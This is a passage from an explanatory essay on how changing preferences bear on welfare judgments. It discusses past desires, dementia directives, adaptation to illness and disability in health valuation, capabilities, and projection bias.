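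Persuasion can leave a buyer worse off by both their old tastes and their new ones. Steedman (2011), in *Advertising, Welfare Economics and Ethics*, considers two parties who exchange two goods, one of whom uses up some goods to make the other want what it is selling. Suppose they start by consuming 50 apples and 50 pears each. The seller uses 3 apples on persuasion, gets a better rate of exchange, and ends up with 52 of each fruit, leaving the buyer with 45 apples and 48 pears. The buyer now has less of both, so they are worse off by any tastes, old or new, on which more fruit is better. However, this compares the bundles by one set of tastes at a time. A buyer who has learned to love apples might still enjoy 45 of them more than they used to enjoy 50.

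### Chosen preferences and policies that change them

More recent work makes preferences part of what economists evaluate. In *Universal Social Orderings* (2014), Marc Fleurbaey and Koichi Tadenuma propose ranking combinations of what people have and what they prefer, so that a single ranking can cover policies that change either. Such a ranking needs some basis for comparing people whose preferences differ, which again raises the problem of finding a common scale.

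In *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (2021), Douglas Bernheim and three co-authors treat preferences as partly chosen. People adopt worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. Someone stuck in a dull job might come to believe that work isn't what matters in life. How readily people change their worldview depends on a trait called mindset flexibility, which determines how much weight they give to the worldview they expect to have, compared with their current one. These weights look much like Pettigrew's, but they describe how a person decides, not whether the person gives their future worldview enough weight.

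Climate policy is a practical example. In *The economics of climate change with endogenous preferences*, Mattauch, Hepburn and colleagues (2022) ask how high a carbon tax should be if the tax itself changes what people want. The tax might make people care more about the environment, which economists call crowding in, or crowd out their concern by turning a moral matter into a question of price. Mattauch and colleagues cite evidence of both effects. Ireland's plastic bag tax seems to have strengthened environmental values. But in a study of food choices by Bruno Lanz and colleagues, a carbon price of £19 a tonne weakened people's motivation so much that offsetting the effect would have required raising the price by as much as £48.

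In their model, a number a between 0 and 1 represents how much people appreciate clean goods compared with dirty ones. Let both goods cost 1 to produce, and suppose the government wants people to consume equal amounts of each. With one of the settings that Mattauch and colleagues use, the tax on the dirty good must satisfy:

1 + tax = √((1 − a) ÷ a), where a = 0.3 + β × tax

β is positive if the tax crowds environmental concern in, and negative if it crowds it out. Solving the equation gives:

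| Effect of the tax on preferences | Tax needed, as a share of the dirty good's price before tax | Resulting appreciation of clean goods |
|---|---|---|
| Crowding in (β = 0.1) | about 40% | 0.34 |
| None (β = 0) | about 53% | 0.30 |
| Crowding out (β = −0.1) | 100% | 0.20 |

A government that ignored crowding out would set the tax at about half the level needed. It can correct this mistake without deciding which preferences should be used to measure welfare, because it only needs to predict what people will buy.

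Working out whether the change makes people better off is harder. Mattauch and colleagues assume either that we can compare a person's utility before and after their tastes change, or that people have preferences about which tastes to have. On the first assumption, people can gain utility by changing their desires to fit the world and coming to like whatever is cheap. They may therefore learn to like dirty goods if those are cheap. The model also leaves open whether caring more about the environment is good for a person. It might improve their self-image or make them miserable about pollution.

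Some benefits don't depend on comparing utility under different tastes. Mattauch and colleagues point out that policies which encourage people to walk, cycle or eat less meat also improve their health. A driver who learns to enjoy cycling probably wanted to avoid heart disease all along, so the health improvement is a benefit by both the old tastes and the new ones, although giving up driving is still a loss by the old tastes.

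## Whether preferences a person no longer holds still count

Philosophers disagree about whether preferences a person no longer holds, such as a new cyclist's former preference for driving, still affect how well their life goes.

### The dying author

To test whether past preferences still count, Bricker considers an author who has lived for posthumous fame. The author has just finished his masterpiece when he falls fatally ill. As his last act, he can send the manuscript to a publisher or withhold it, in which case nobody will ever discover it. He no longer cares about fame, and he did not reach this view on a whim or in a frenzy.

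Bricker's theory of prudence is "bidirectional", meaning that it counts past preferences as well as present and future ones. Suppose a writer spends forty years rating a life with publication 30 points above one without it, then rates it 30 points below during his last month. On Bricker's theory he should publish, because his final preference would have to be more than 480 times as strong to outweigh the previous 480 months in the average.

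Bricker also describes a "future-directed" prudence that ignores the past. It clearly recommends that the author keep the manuscript back, because none of his present or future preferences favours publishing it. But when he was young those forty years lay ahead of him, so it recommended a plan to write and publish the book. The plan has become imprudent only because time has passed. He could have protected it by leaving the manuscript with a solicitor, with orders to publish it even if he objected at the end. Strotz's savers also had reason to bind their later selves, but unlike them the author has no present bias.

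### Venice and the abandoned poems

Parfit raises this problem for the view that we should fulfil our desires over a whole lifetime. In his example, you have worked for fifty years to save Venice and paid regularly into a preservation fund. Your two strongest desires are that the city survives and that you are one of its saviours, and you want both even if you later stop caring. Then, with only a few years left to live, a new passion makes you stop caring about Venice. If long-lasting desires count for more, it may be worse for you to stop paying, even though you will never again want to pay.

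Parfit finds it plausible that people can ignore a desire they lost by changing their mind about what is worth wanting. But the same reasoning applies to future desires, so Nagel's young man could ignore his later love of status because he now thinks status worthless. The reasoning also doesn't cover desires that fade without such a change of mind. Between the ages of 7 and 24, Parfit most wanted to be a poet, and he wanted this whether or not the desire lasted. He lost the desire without coming to think any less of poetry. Most of us would find it hard to believe that he still had a strong reason to write poems.

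Anyone who thinks a desire stops counting once the person no longer holds it must accept that the timing of a desire can matter. This makes it harder to explain why future desires should count as much as present ones. The obvious explanation is that the future self will be there to enjoy or mind the result, but this appeals to how people feel, not to whether they get what they want.

The poems may also be a misleading example. Writing poems he no longer wants to write would take Parfit years, whereas the author only has to post a parcel. A past desire could count for something without being worth years of drudgery.

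### Brandt's birthday present

The philosopher Richard Brandt once defended a desire theory of welfare, but came to think that no version could handle changing desires. In his chapter of *The Limits of Utilitarianism* (1982), a father is choosing between a ten-speed bicycle and a Greek lexicon for his son's twentieth birthday. From age 6 to 18, the son's desire for a bicycle has a strength of 10 and his desire for a lexicon 0. From 19 until some time after the birthday, the strengths are 5 and 15. After that, his desire for the bicycle stays at 5 and his desire for the lexicon drops to 1.

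Suppose the enthusiasm for Greek lasts until he turns 21, and add up the figures for each year of his life:

| Ages counted | Bicycle | Lexicon |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 22 | 150 | 32 |
| 20 to 22 | 15 | 17 |
| 20 to 70 | 255 | 65 |
| 20 only | 5 | 15 |

Excluding past preferences can reverse the evaluation, and counting preferences further into the future can reverse it again. Brandt finds it artificial to count every year, because the bicycle then gets credit even for days when the boy never thought about it. It would also be strange for a man to base a decision now partly on what he wanted ten years ago.

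Brandt admits that a desire theorist has trouble justifying ignoring past desires. A happiness theorist has good reason to look only forward, because nobody can change how happy they were in the past, but we can still bring about the things people used to want.

Brandt also discusses a case from Parfit and James Griffin. For most of his life, a sceptic who rebelled against a religious upbringing has wanted no priest to attend his death. On his deathbed he weakens, as he feared he would, and asks for one. If his past desires don't count, we should send for the priest. Brandt suggests that anyone uncomfortable with this could dismiss the deathbed wish as not "ideal". Pettigrew objects that if we ignore the man's past wishes as well, he has no wishes left to guide us.

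Pettigrew argues that the sceptic hasn't really changed his values, and that terror is tempting him to act against them. By contrast, if an atheist found God during repeated visits to Michelangelo's *Pietà* and was then fatally injured on the way home, few people would think it wrong for her to call a priest. Pettigrew's account explains the sceptic's case well, but it doesn't help with the author, who changed his mind calmly.

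### Getting what you want while you still want it

Brandt responded by measuring welfare by happiness instead of desires. *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* (Heathwood 2006) describes a less drastic response, the concurrence view, on which you benefit only if you want something at the same time as you get it. Suppose you have always wanted rock and roll at your fiftieth birthday, but a week beforehand your tastes change for good and you want easy listening. It would be absurd to play rock and roll because you wanted it for all those years. On the concurrence view, your past desires matter only as evidence of what you want now or will want later.

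The birthday case supports this view less than it seems to. You probably wanted rock and roll because you expected to enjoy it, so your wish lapsed when you stopped liking it, like the diner's wish for dessert. The author's wish for fame did not depend on expecting to enjoy it.

The concurrence view also seems to imply that posthumous fame can't benefit an author who wanted it until he died, because it arrives after he has stopped wanting anything. Dorsey (2011), in *Desire-satisfaction and Welfare as Temporal*, objects that many desires are about the future, and that a desire theory ought to count them. Desire theorists usually accept that people can benefit from things they never experience. A father who wants to be a good parent may be better off because his efforts helped his children succeed, even if he never finds out. If their success can benefit him without his knowing about it, Dorsey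 sees no reason why it can't also benefit him when it comes after his desire has ended. Bruckner, in *Present desire satisfaction and past well-being*, also argues that satisfying desires a person no longer holds affects their wellbeing.

Heathwood can avoid Dorsey's objection, because the theory Heathwood actually prefers requires people to believe that they are getting what they want. On that theory, the author in the example benefited from decades of expecting to be famous, and publication adds nothing. This view is consistent, but it implies that a false belief is as good for him as a true one, which many people drawn to desire theories will not accept.

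If past desires count, we have to choose among the three versions of this view that Bykvist distinguishes. Dorsey defends the attitude version. He imagines someone who wants in 2010 to climb Everest in 2012, comes to dread the idea in 2011, and has to climb it anyway. Since the climber hates the climb by 2012, any benefit from fulfilling the earlier desire must make 2010 go better, when the climber still had it.

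This doesn't require the climb to change the past by causing something in 2010. Kauppinen, in *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*, borrows a comparison from the philosopher Arthur Danto: nobody in 1618 could have known that the Thirty Years War had begun, because that description depended on later events.

The main views have different implications for the dying author:

| View | Does publication benefit him? | When? |
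|---|---|---|
| Attitude version (Dorsey) | Yes | During the years he wanted fame |
| Object version | Yes | After his death, when fame comes |
| Satisfaction version (Bykvist) | Yes | At no single time |
| Concurrence | No | Never |
| Belief (Heathwood's preferred theory) | No, but expecting fame did | While he wanted and expected it |

### Cooperating with an earlier self

Even if the author can benefit his younger self, he may wonder why he should. Dorsey's *Prudence and Past Selves* (2018) offers an answer, which Kauppinen sets out and criticises. It concerns long-term projects, not pleasures or passing wishes. If you start knitting a sweater today, you rely on your future self to respect the work you have done and finish it. But you are also the future self of someone who started other projects. If you expect your later selves to cooperate with you but refuse to cooperate with your earlier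 ones, you are like someone who expects other people to return favours but never returns any.

The argument is persuasive for someone in the middle of life, who always has projects that later selves will need to finish. It is less persuasive for the dying author. He has no later selves and isn't asking anyone to finish anything, so he can refuse to cooperate without being inconsistent in what he now expects.

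Kauppinen objects that Dorsey wavers on whether a person's past and present selves are separate. If they are separate, your present self may be treating your past self badly, but it isn't neglecting anything it owes *itself*. If they are both you at different times, you have as much reason to care about your past good as about your present good, and don't need an argument from cooperation.

Kauppinen accepts the second option. Economists warn against honouring sunk costs, such as going to a concert you no longer want to hear just because you paid $120 for the ticket. Kauppinen agrees about the ticket, because going to the concert won't make the ticket a better investment. But what you do now can sometimes change what your earlier efforts amounted to. Publishing would turn the author's forty years of work into a success, so on this account those years are not yet a sunk cost.

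However, Kauppinen also considers whether the aim was worthwhile. Suppose you were developing solar cells, but joined a cult just before a breakthrough and now want to fill a lake with trash. Kauppinen thinks it would be better for you to finish the solar cells. If you had started with the trash and moved on to solar cells, you should forget the lake. When the two aims are equally worthwhile, your present one normally takes priority. These answers are sensible, but they depend heavily on the worth of the aims, which a strict preference theorist can't appeal to.

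### Dementia and earlier instructions

People sometimes write advance directives, instructions about their care in case they lose the capacity to decide. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a real patient with Alzheimer's disease who seemed remarkably happy. He supposed that, while well, she had signed a directive refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed dementia. Dworkin distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying one's day, from critical interests, which concern living by one's convictions about what makes a life good. He argued that Margo's earlier convictions still stood because she could no longer form new ones, and concluded that treating her would violate her autonomy and would not serve her interests overall.

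The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that many people care less about the overall shape of their lives than Dworkin assumed, and that people write directives without knowing what dementia will be like for them. Dresser would give priority to the patient as she is now, who has an interest in continuing a life she enjoys.

Pettigrew (2023), in *Dementia, decision-making, and changing selves*, doubts that the earlier self should automatically prevail. If a person is a series of selves, none of them is the "real" one whom the others might betray. Earlier selves may have a claim over the person's estate because they made sacrifices to build it. Such a claim is harder to find when a lifelong vegetarian with dementia asks for meat.

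Pettigrew also separates what people with dementia want from what they believe. Dementia can make it harder to work out the consequences of a choice, and carers can help with that, but that doesn't mean the person's values are less legitimate. Pettigrew has spent twenty years helping to run a club for adults with cognitive and learning disabilities. Carers there are rarely tempted to override what members want, and nobody compares the members with an earlier self who had no disability.

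This is a good reason not to dismiss Margo's present preferences, but it doesn't show that they should take priority over her earlier ones. Decades of earlier selves could still outweigh a few years of later ones in Pettigrew's own weighted average.

The distinction between values and beliefs applies to the earlier self too. If Margo refused treatment because she expected dementia to make her miserable, she was wrong about the facts, and her directive is a poor guide even to what she wanted then. If she thought such a life would be undignified however happy she was, the conflict between her earlier and later selves is real. A directive would be much more useful if it made clear which reason its author had.

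### What the law requires

The Netherlands and Quebec both allow assisted death on the basis of an advance request, but in neither place is the request enough on its own. Dutch law permits a doctor to act on a written request from someone who can no longer express their will. In 2016, a doctor relied on such a request to end the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia, after putting a sedative in her coffee. A court acquitted the doctor, and in April 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court let the acquittal stand. It ruled that a written request can take the place of a spoken one, but that the patient must still be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. The doctor must also watch for behaviour suggesting that the patient's situation differs from the one described in the request.

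Such deaths are rare. The official Dutch review committees received just under 10,000 reports of euthanasia in 2024. A little over 400 involved dementia, and fewer than ten of those concerned people in its later stages.

Quebec began accepting advance requests for assisted death on 30 October 2024, although Canada's federal criminal law did not provide for them. The person must already have been diagnosed with a serious and incurable illness that will take away their capacity to consent. They describe the symptoms that should trigger the request. Clinicians can later act on it only if the person also appears to be suffering unbearably, and they must respect a refusal. A contented patient like Margo would therefore not qualify in either place. Refusing treatment, as in Dworkin's example, falls under different rules.

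### Authority without benefit

A directive can be binding even if following it doesn't benefit the patient. We let competent adults refuse treatment that would be good for them, because the decision is theirs to make. If that authority extends to a time when they can no longer decide, doctors may have to follow Margo's directive even if Dresser is right about what is good for her now. Conversely, her earlier preferences might affect how well her life goes without giving her younger self any right to command her doctors. The law on directives is therefore weak evidence about wellbeing.

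To settle the dispute about wellbeing, we would first have to set aside wishes that were conditional on the person continuing to hold them, and wishes that rested on false predictions. The author's wish for the book to appear is neither kind. The remaining question is whether an event can benefit someone who neither experiences it nor still wants it. People who already accept that a father can benefit from successes he never hears about have little reason to deny that the author's life goes better if the book appears. Bykvist's view, which treats the benefit as a good of the whole life, fits this conclusion best because it doesn't imply that the author's last hours go any better.

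The same approach would let Margo's earlier convictions count towards how well her life goes as a whole, without denying that her present days are good for her. Deciding whether to treat her would still require weighing those convictions against the good of her present days, and nobody has a convincing way to do that.

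## Adaptation to illness and hardship, and standards other than preference

Unlike Margo, most people who adjust to an illness or disability keep their mental faculties, and they often rate their lives more highly than healthy people expect. If wellbeing depends on getting what one prefers, learning to prefer the life one has seems to make one better off. But people also adjust to poverty and subordination, and it is harder to believe that a woman who has stopped hoping for an education loses nothing by going without one.

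### How patients and healthy people rate an illness

In 1978, Sackett and Torrance asked people to rate the quality of life on dialysis from 0 to 1. Patients gave it 0.56 on average, and healthy people gave it 0.39. Gaps like this have three main explanations. Patients may have adapted, so their lives go better than they did at first. They may use the scale differently, calling a day good if it is good for someone on dialysis. Or healthy people may predict badly, perhaps because they overlook adaptation.

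To test the predictions, Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, compared 49 patients with 49 healthy people of similar age, race, sex and education. The patients typically spent about three hours on a dialysis machine three times a week. For seven days, everyone carried a handheld computer that beeped at random moments and asked about their mood just before the beep, from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). They also estimated their average mood in various circumstances:

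| | Dialysis patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Mood recorded during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Mood they remembered afterwards | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Mood they imagined having on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Mood they imagined if they had never had kidney disease | 1.16 | Not asked |

Healthy people expected to be unhappy on dialysis, whereas the patients were in a fairly good mood. The two groups' recorded moods differed by 0.13, which could be due to chance, though a study of this size could easily miss a real difference of 0.13. The patients remembered their moods accurately, so they don't seem to have been pretending to be happier than they were. But they overestimated how happy they would have been with healthy kidneys, so even people who have adapted don't realise how much they have adapted.

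Only about a third of the eligible patients agreed to take part. Those who declined but answered a short questionnaire reported a similar average mood, 0.74, which makes it less likely that mainly cheerful patients volunteered. Patients who had died or stopped dialysis could not answer.

### Real adaptation or a different scale

The mood records don't rule out the possibility that patients come to use the rating scale differently, because a patient may call a feeling "very pleasant" that a healthy person would call "slightly pleasant". Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues tested this in *Are They Really That Happy?* (2008) by asking 265 people with lung disease, 366 with diabetes and 456 with neither to rate 25 conditions, from dandruff to paralysis from the neck down. Patients ranked their own disease more favourably than other participants did, but their average rating for all the conditions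 was much like everyone else's. If they had simply been more generous with their ratings, they would have rated every condition higher and left the order unchanged.

A patient could still apply a lenient standard only to their own disease. This seems less likely because Lacey and colleagues showed people their ratings in order and let them make changes, but the ranking test can't rule it out.

Another test, the time trade-off, asks people how many years in full health they would accept in place of a longer period with the condition. If someone thinks eight healthy years are as good as ten years with a colostomy (an opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag), life with a colostomy gets a value of 0.8. A year is the same length for everyone, so changes in how people use words or numbers should affect this method less. *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* compares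 it with a simple rating scale in people recovering from spinal cord injuries. The paper tentatively concludes that these patients showed both effects, because their time trade-offs reflected adaptation they had correctly expected, while a changing scale biased their ratings.

Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006), in *Misremembering colostomies?*, used time trade-offs to compare how 95 people with a colostomy, 100 whose colostomy had been reversed, and 567 members of the public valued life with one. The former patients valued it much less than current patients did, and about as little as the public. Smith and colleagues suggest that the former patients had forgotten what it was like and relied on a theory of how a colostomy must have affected them. But their preferences may also have changed back once they recovered. In either case, having lived with a condition doesn't give people a fixed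 view of its value.

The prospect of recovery may hinder adaptation. *Happily Hopeless* (Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2009) followed 71 patients for six months after surgery that had left them with a colostomy or a similar opening. Patients rated their lives from 0 (the worst possible life for them) to 10 (the best). The average rating rose from 5.57 to 6.89 among patients whose condition was permanent, but fell from 5.80 to 5.29 among those who might have it reversed, although the two groups had similar symptoms. The sample shrank to 33 by the end, but the patients who answered at both dates showed the same pattern.

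The most natural interpretation is that hope gets in the way of adaptation, but the two groups may also have understood the top of the ladder differently. Patients who expect to recover can compare their lives now with life without the bag, which patients who will always need it may no longer consider possible. The scores of the permanent group might then rise because the best life they can imagine has got worse. It is hard to say whether this is adaptation or a change of scale, since coming to expect less may be exactly how people adapt.

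Adaptation also has limits. Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005), in *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy*, found that people in pain gave their condition a lower value than the public did, perhaps because pain has no outward sign. *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years* mentions one meta-analysis that found no significant overall difference between patients and the public, and a larger, more recent one that found a significant difference. We therefore can't assume that the results for dialysis apply to every illness.

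### Why a health service has to choose

Many health services compare treatments by the quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, that they produce. A year in full health counts as 1, and a year in a state worth 0.5 counts as half. Suppose we use the two ratings of dialysis from 1978 as these values:

| | Patients' values | Public's values |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a patient alive on dialysis for another year | 0.56 | 0.39 |
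| Giving a patient a year of full health instead of dialysis | 0.44 | 0.61 |

Using patients' values makes it more worthwhile to prolong their lives and less worthwhile to cure them. Using the public's values has the opposite effect, so neither choice simply favours patients.

In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which judges whether treatments are worth their cost, requires values for health states to come from a representative sample of the UK public. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) considers replacing values from the early 1990s with those from a new survey. When applied to 39 past decisions, the new values raised total QALYs both with and without the treatment, which suggests that the public now considers ill health less bad, although the survey methods had also changed. The cost per QALY fell by a median of 12% for cancer drugs but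 rose by a median of 59% for drugs that relieved other conditions, such as migraine and psoriasis, without prolonging life. NICE has since adopted the new values, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* by ABPI, the British pharmaceutical industry's trade association. NICE had acknowledged beforehand that the change would probably put some disabled people at a disadvantage.

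Most countries' guidelines also call for the public's values. *Influence of response shift and disposition on patient-reported outcomes* attributes this to democratic legitimacy, since the money belongs to the public. Legitimacy is a reason to let the public decide, but it doesn't show that they know how well patients' lives go. Kahneman (2008) argued in a lecture that asking sighted people how bad it would be to go blind measures their fear. Better information may reduce this error. Ubel reports that members of the public rated life with paraplegia higher after an exercise in which they considered how they had adapted to past difficulties.

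Once we correct for false predictions, the remaining disagreement between the healthy public and patients looks like one between a person's earlier and later selves. The public has the preferences most of us have before we fall ill, and patients have those we would probably end up with. One argument for accepting patients' values as they are, noted in *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation*, is that their changed standards are part of coping. Whether we should accept them depends on whether coping can also hide a loss.

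### Sour grapes and small hopes

Jon Elster took the title of *Sour Grapes* (1983) from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Bagenstos and Schlanger, in *Hedonic Damages, Hedonic Adaptation, and Disability*, quote his observation that "people tend to adjust their aspirations to their possibilities." Elster calls the resulting preferences adaptive, a use of the word unrelated to von Weizsäcker's formal condition. They are suspect because they change without the person's awareness, to spare the person frustration. Elster contrasts this with deliberately training oneself to want less, as the Stoics recommended, and with learning from experience. One sign of the difference is that people tend to want the thing again when it comes within reach, whereas they don't usually unlearn what they have learned.

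The colostomy studies fit this description uncomfortably well. Patients adjusted when their colostomies could not be reversed, and former patients valued life with a colostomy no more highly than people who had never had one. The second comparison is between different people, so it doesn't prove that anyone's preferences reversed. But even if they did, the dialysis patients' good moods suggest that adjusting, however it comes about, can bring real enjoyment.

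The economist Amartya Sen argued that utility is a poor measure of how badly off people are when they have never had much to hope for, because they have learned to take pleasure in small mercies. One of his examples is a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of the widows did, although widows were among the most deprived people in the region. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, who had no reliable supply of clean water and apparently felt no anger about it until a government programme taught them that their conditions could be different. They then began to demand clean water and electricity.

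A preference theorist can explain much of this while still judging welfare by preferences. The women in Andhra Pradesh presumably disliked being thirsty and ill all along, and they didn't ask for clean water because they didn't think they could get it. Their expectations had adapted more than their basic preferences. The widows may have judged their health by a low standard. If so, their answers reflect a change of scale and are weak evidence of what they wanted.

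If the basic preferences have changed too, looking to the past may not help, since someone deprived from birth may never have wanted more. We could compare possible lives instead, as Bricker and Bykvist do. If a woman rates her life at 4 but would have rated it at 9 had she gone to school, both theories imply that school would have been better for her, even though she has no wish to have gone. But suppose she rates her present life at 8, while school would have given her ambitions she could only partly fulfil, so that she would have rated that life at 6. Both theories then imply that she is better off without school. Anyone who rejects this conclusion needs a standard that doesn't depend on her attitudes.

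### Disability and the charge of adaptation

Critics sometimes use the same reasoning to dismiss what disabled people report about their lives. *Whom should we ask?* reviews arguments about whose valuations of health are most accurate. The arguments it lists for trusting the public over patients include the example of a happy slave who prefers slavery to freedom even though slavery undermines their real interests.

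The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects that this reasoning assumes what it is supposed to prove. On Nussbaum's account, a preference is adaptive only if limited options have led someone to settle for something worse. To call a disabled person's contentment adaptive in this sense, we must already believe that disability is worse, so we can't use the adaptation as evidence for that belief. Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?*, quotes Barnes's comparison with the 1950s, when most people thought it was common sense that being gay was worse than being straight. If they had dismissed gay people's contentment as adaptation to a bad situation, no testimony could have changed their minds.

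Barnes is right that the charge needs independent support. We have that support for malnutrition, because it causes weakness and early death, which malnourished people also try to avoid. For deafness or wheelchair use, much more of the evidence is how people feel about their lives, and we can't discard just the favourable part of it.

This doesn't establish that disability makes nobody worse off. In *Disability, Minority, and Difference* (2009), Barnes defends a view on which disability is in no way sub-optimal, but allows that having one may be a harm in a restricted sense. Marsh thinks disabled people's testimony gives us better reason to value disability than to conclude that disabled people are no worse off. Someone can sincerely treasure a life without knowing how it compares with one they have never led, and the dialysis study shows that people can misjudge that comparison in either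 direction.

Begon (2020), in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, points out that calling a preference "adaptive" can mean either that it is a bad guide to what is good for the person or that it is a bad guide to what they are owed. A wheelchair user who is happy to stay at home may be right about her own good. Her city should still put in ramps, because her right to get around doesn't depend on how much she wants to. Begon's distinction lets us ignore some preferences when deciding what people are entitled to, without calling anyone irrational. It leaves open how to tell which preferences are bad guides to a person's own good.

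### Good afterwards and bad beforehand

On this question, Rosa Terlazzo argues in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* (2018) that one adaptive preference can be good for a person from one point in time and bad from another. To see how, suppose a girl could either marry early into a household that will keep her at home, or train for a career. Whichever she does will shape what she wants:

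| | Life at home | Career |
|---|---|---|
| Judged if she stays at home | 6 | 2 |
| Judged if she has the career | 1 | 9 |

Before she marries, the career is the better prospect, because she would like it more (9) than life at home (6). Twenty years into the marriage, however, a career would be worth only 2 to the person she has become. Terlazzo claims that both judgements hold on all the most widely defended accounts of wellbeing.

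The two judgments are consistent because they concern different alternatives. The girl chooses between two people she could become, whereas the woman compares two lives for someone with her present tastes. This is why we can object to raising girls to want little without telling contented grandmothers that their lives are bad for them.

But the second judgement takes the woman's tastes as fixed. If a few months at college would change them, her alternative is worth closer to 9, minus whatever she would lose in the change. The women in Andhra Pradesh came to demand more once they heard they could have it. Before we decide that an adaptive preference has become good for someone, we should find out how easily it would change again.

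### Measuring happiness instead

The problem may be using preferences at all. Brandt turned to happiness for this reason, and the simplest way to follow him is to add up how people feel from moment to moment, as Riis and colleagues did for a week. A change of preferences then causes no conflict. If Nagel's young man enjoys his risks and the old man enjoys his security, both enjoyments count when they occur, and nobody has to decide which of them is right about risk.

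This approach leaves out everything people want apart from feeling good. If dialysis patients are nearly as cheerful as everyone else, curing them would add little to their happiness except by lengthening their lives. Yet the patients would presumably still want a cure. Riis and colleagues point out that people may fear illness for its effects on meaning, achievement and identity as well as on mood. Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, consider people's choices and their experiences as guides to policy, and find that neither is sufficient on its own.

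A happiness measure also makes Sen's problem worse. A preference theorist can count someone's wish for clean water even after they have given up hope of getting it. But if their mood has recovered, the lack of clean water no longer lowers their score on a happiness measure. Taking Bricker's complacency pill would also count as an improvement on such a measure.

Many researchers and philosophers use a richer notion of happiness, as satisfaction with one's life by one's own standards. This notion takes account of what a person cares about, but it is unstable because those standards can change. Bykvist argues in *Happiness in a Flux?* that plausible rules for comparing someone's happiness in two lives contradict each other, a difficulty similar to the one that led him to give up Dominance. Suppose you would be quite satisfied with life as a parent, and neither satisfied nor dissatisfied with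 a childless life, but in either life you would judge the childless one better. You would seem to be happier as a parent, because you would be more satisfied with that life, yet also happier childless, because that life is better by the standards you would have in either case. Both judgments rest on principles that look sound, but we have to give up one of them.

The ladder in *Happily Hopeless* measures happiness in this richer sense, so its scores have the same ambiguity. Momentary moods avoid Bykvist's problem because a person can have a pleasant feeling without a standard, but reporting that feeling on a scale requires one.

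### Capabilities

Sen and Nussbaum propose looking at people's capabilities, meaning what they are really able to do and be, such as being well nourished, moving about freely or taking part in politics. A person who fasts and a person who starves may eat equally little, but only the first has the capability to eat well. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities that every society should secure for its members up to some threshold, but Sen prefers to leave the list to public discussion.

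Under this standard, a change in a person's preferences does not change the evaluation of their welfare. The widows lacked proper food and medical care whether or not they complained, and a woman who comes to accept being kept at home is no freer than she was before. A government also cannot improve its record by persuading people to expect less.

Judging lives by a list means giving up the idea that people's own standards decide how well their lives go. Somebody has to choose the list, and Barnes's objection applies if it treats a disabled person as lacking something essential that they don't miss. We can soften this objection by reading the list as an account of what people are owed, along the lines of Begon's distinction, but then it no longer measures how well off they are. The list is also little help in many of the cases where preferences conflict. The philosopher choosing between Oxford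 and Sweden has the capability to lead either life, and he wants to know which would be better for him.

### Opportunity without a list

Sugden, who criticized Thaler and Sunstein's test for nudges, has proposed a standard that requires neither a list nor stable preferences. His opportunity criterion holds that having more options is in a person's interest. If you can choose from everything you could choose before and something else, you are at least as well placed, whatever you turn out to want. Sugden has in mind someone who treats all their choices as their own, including past ones they wouldn't make now and future ones they can't predict, and so doesn't need to ask which of their selves is the true one.

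The criterion therefore deals with changing preferences more simply than any of the theories that combine them, and it deals with some kinds of deprivation too. Closing a school to girls takes away an option even if none of them wants to go. But the criterion can only compare sets of options when one contains the other. If a health service can afford either a kidney clinic or a hip clinic, each gives people something that the other doesn't, so the criterion doesn't rank them. It also captures little of the harm of pain, which may leave a person able to do everything they did before while making all of it worse.

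People sometimes want fewer options, as Strotz did when he arranged to be paid more slowly. Sugden doubts that people want to restrict themselves as often as behavioural economists suppose. He may be right about shoppers, but his doubt is less convincing for the author in Bricker's example, who had reason to prevent himself from making the choice when he was dying.

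## How well people predict their future preferences

The author in Bricker's example could protect his book from his dying self only if he foresaw, while he still wanted fame, that he might stop wanting it. Anyone who bases a choice on later preferences needs this kind of foresight. Even under Sidgwick's formula, which uses present desires to evaluate every future, people must imagine how they would feel about each future when it came.

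Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, review evidence that people usually know which way their tastes will change but underestimate how far. They call this projection bias, because people project their current tastes onto the future.

### A mixture of present and future tastes

In their model, a person's prediction lies somewhere between the truth and how they feel now:

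predicted value = (1 − α) × true later value + α × value in the present state

The "state" is whatever affects the person's tastes at the time, such as hunger, mood or habit. If α is 0, they predict their future tastes correctly, and if it is 1, they expect their tastes to stay as they are now.

Suppose you see a tent in a shop on a sunny Saturday. A day's use of it would be worth 30 to you in your present mood, but on average it will be worth only 10. If α, the weight you give your present mood, is 0.4, you predict that a day's use will be worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 30 = 18. You realise that the value will fall, but you expect it to fall by 12 when on average it will fall by 20.

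An experiment with coffee mugs by Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein fits this pattern well. People who had been given a mug wanted $6.37 on average to sell it, while people without one offered $1.85. The owners guessed that buyers would pay $3.93, and the buyers guessed that owners would ask $4.39. Both guesses are a little over halfway from the guesser's own price to the other group's actual price, which corresponds to an α of about 0.45. Loewenstein and Adler found a similar error when people predicted their own prices rather than each other's. People who imagined owning a mug named a lower selling price than they wanted once they had it.

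The formula simplifies by using the same α for every kind of state, although someone who is neither thirsty nor addicted to cocaine can probably imagine thirst much better than addiction. Noise may be an exception to the general pattern, because people expect to get used to it but tend to find it more and more irritating.

### Habits, addictions and purchases

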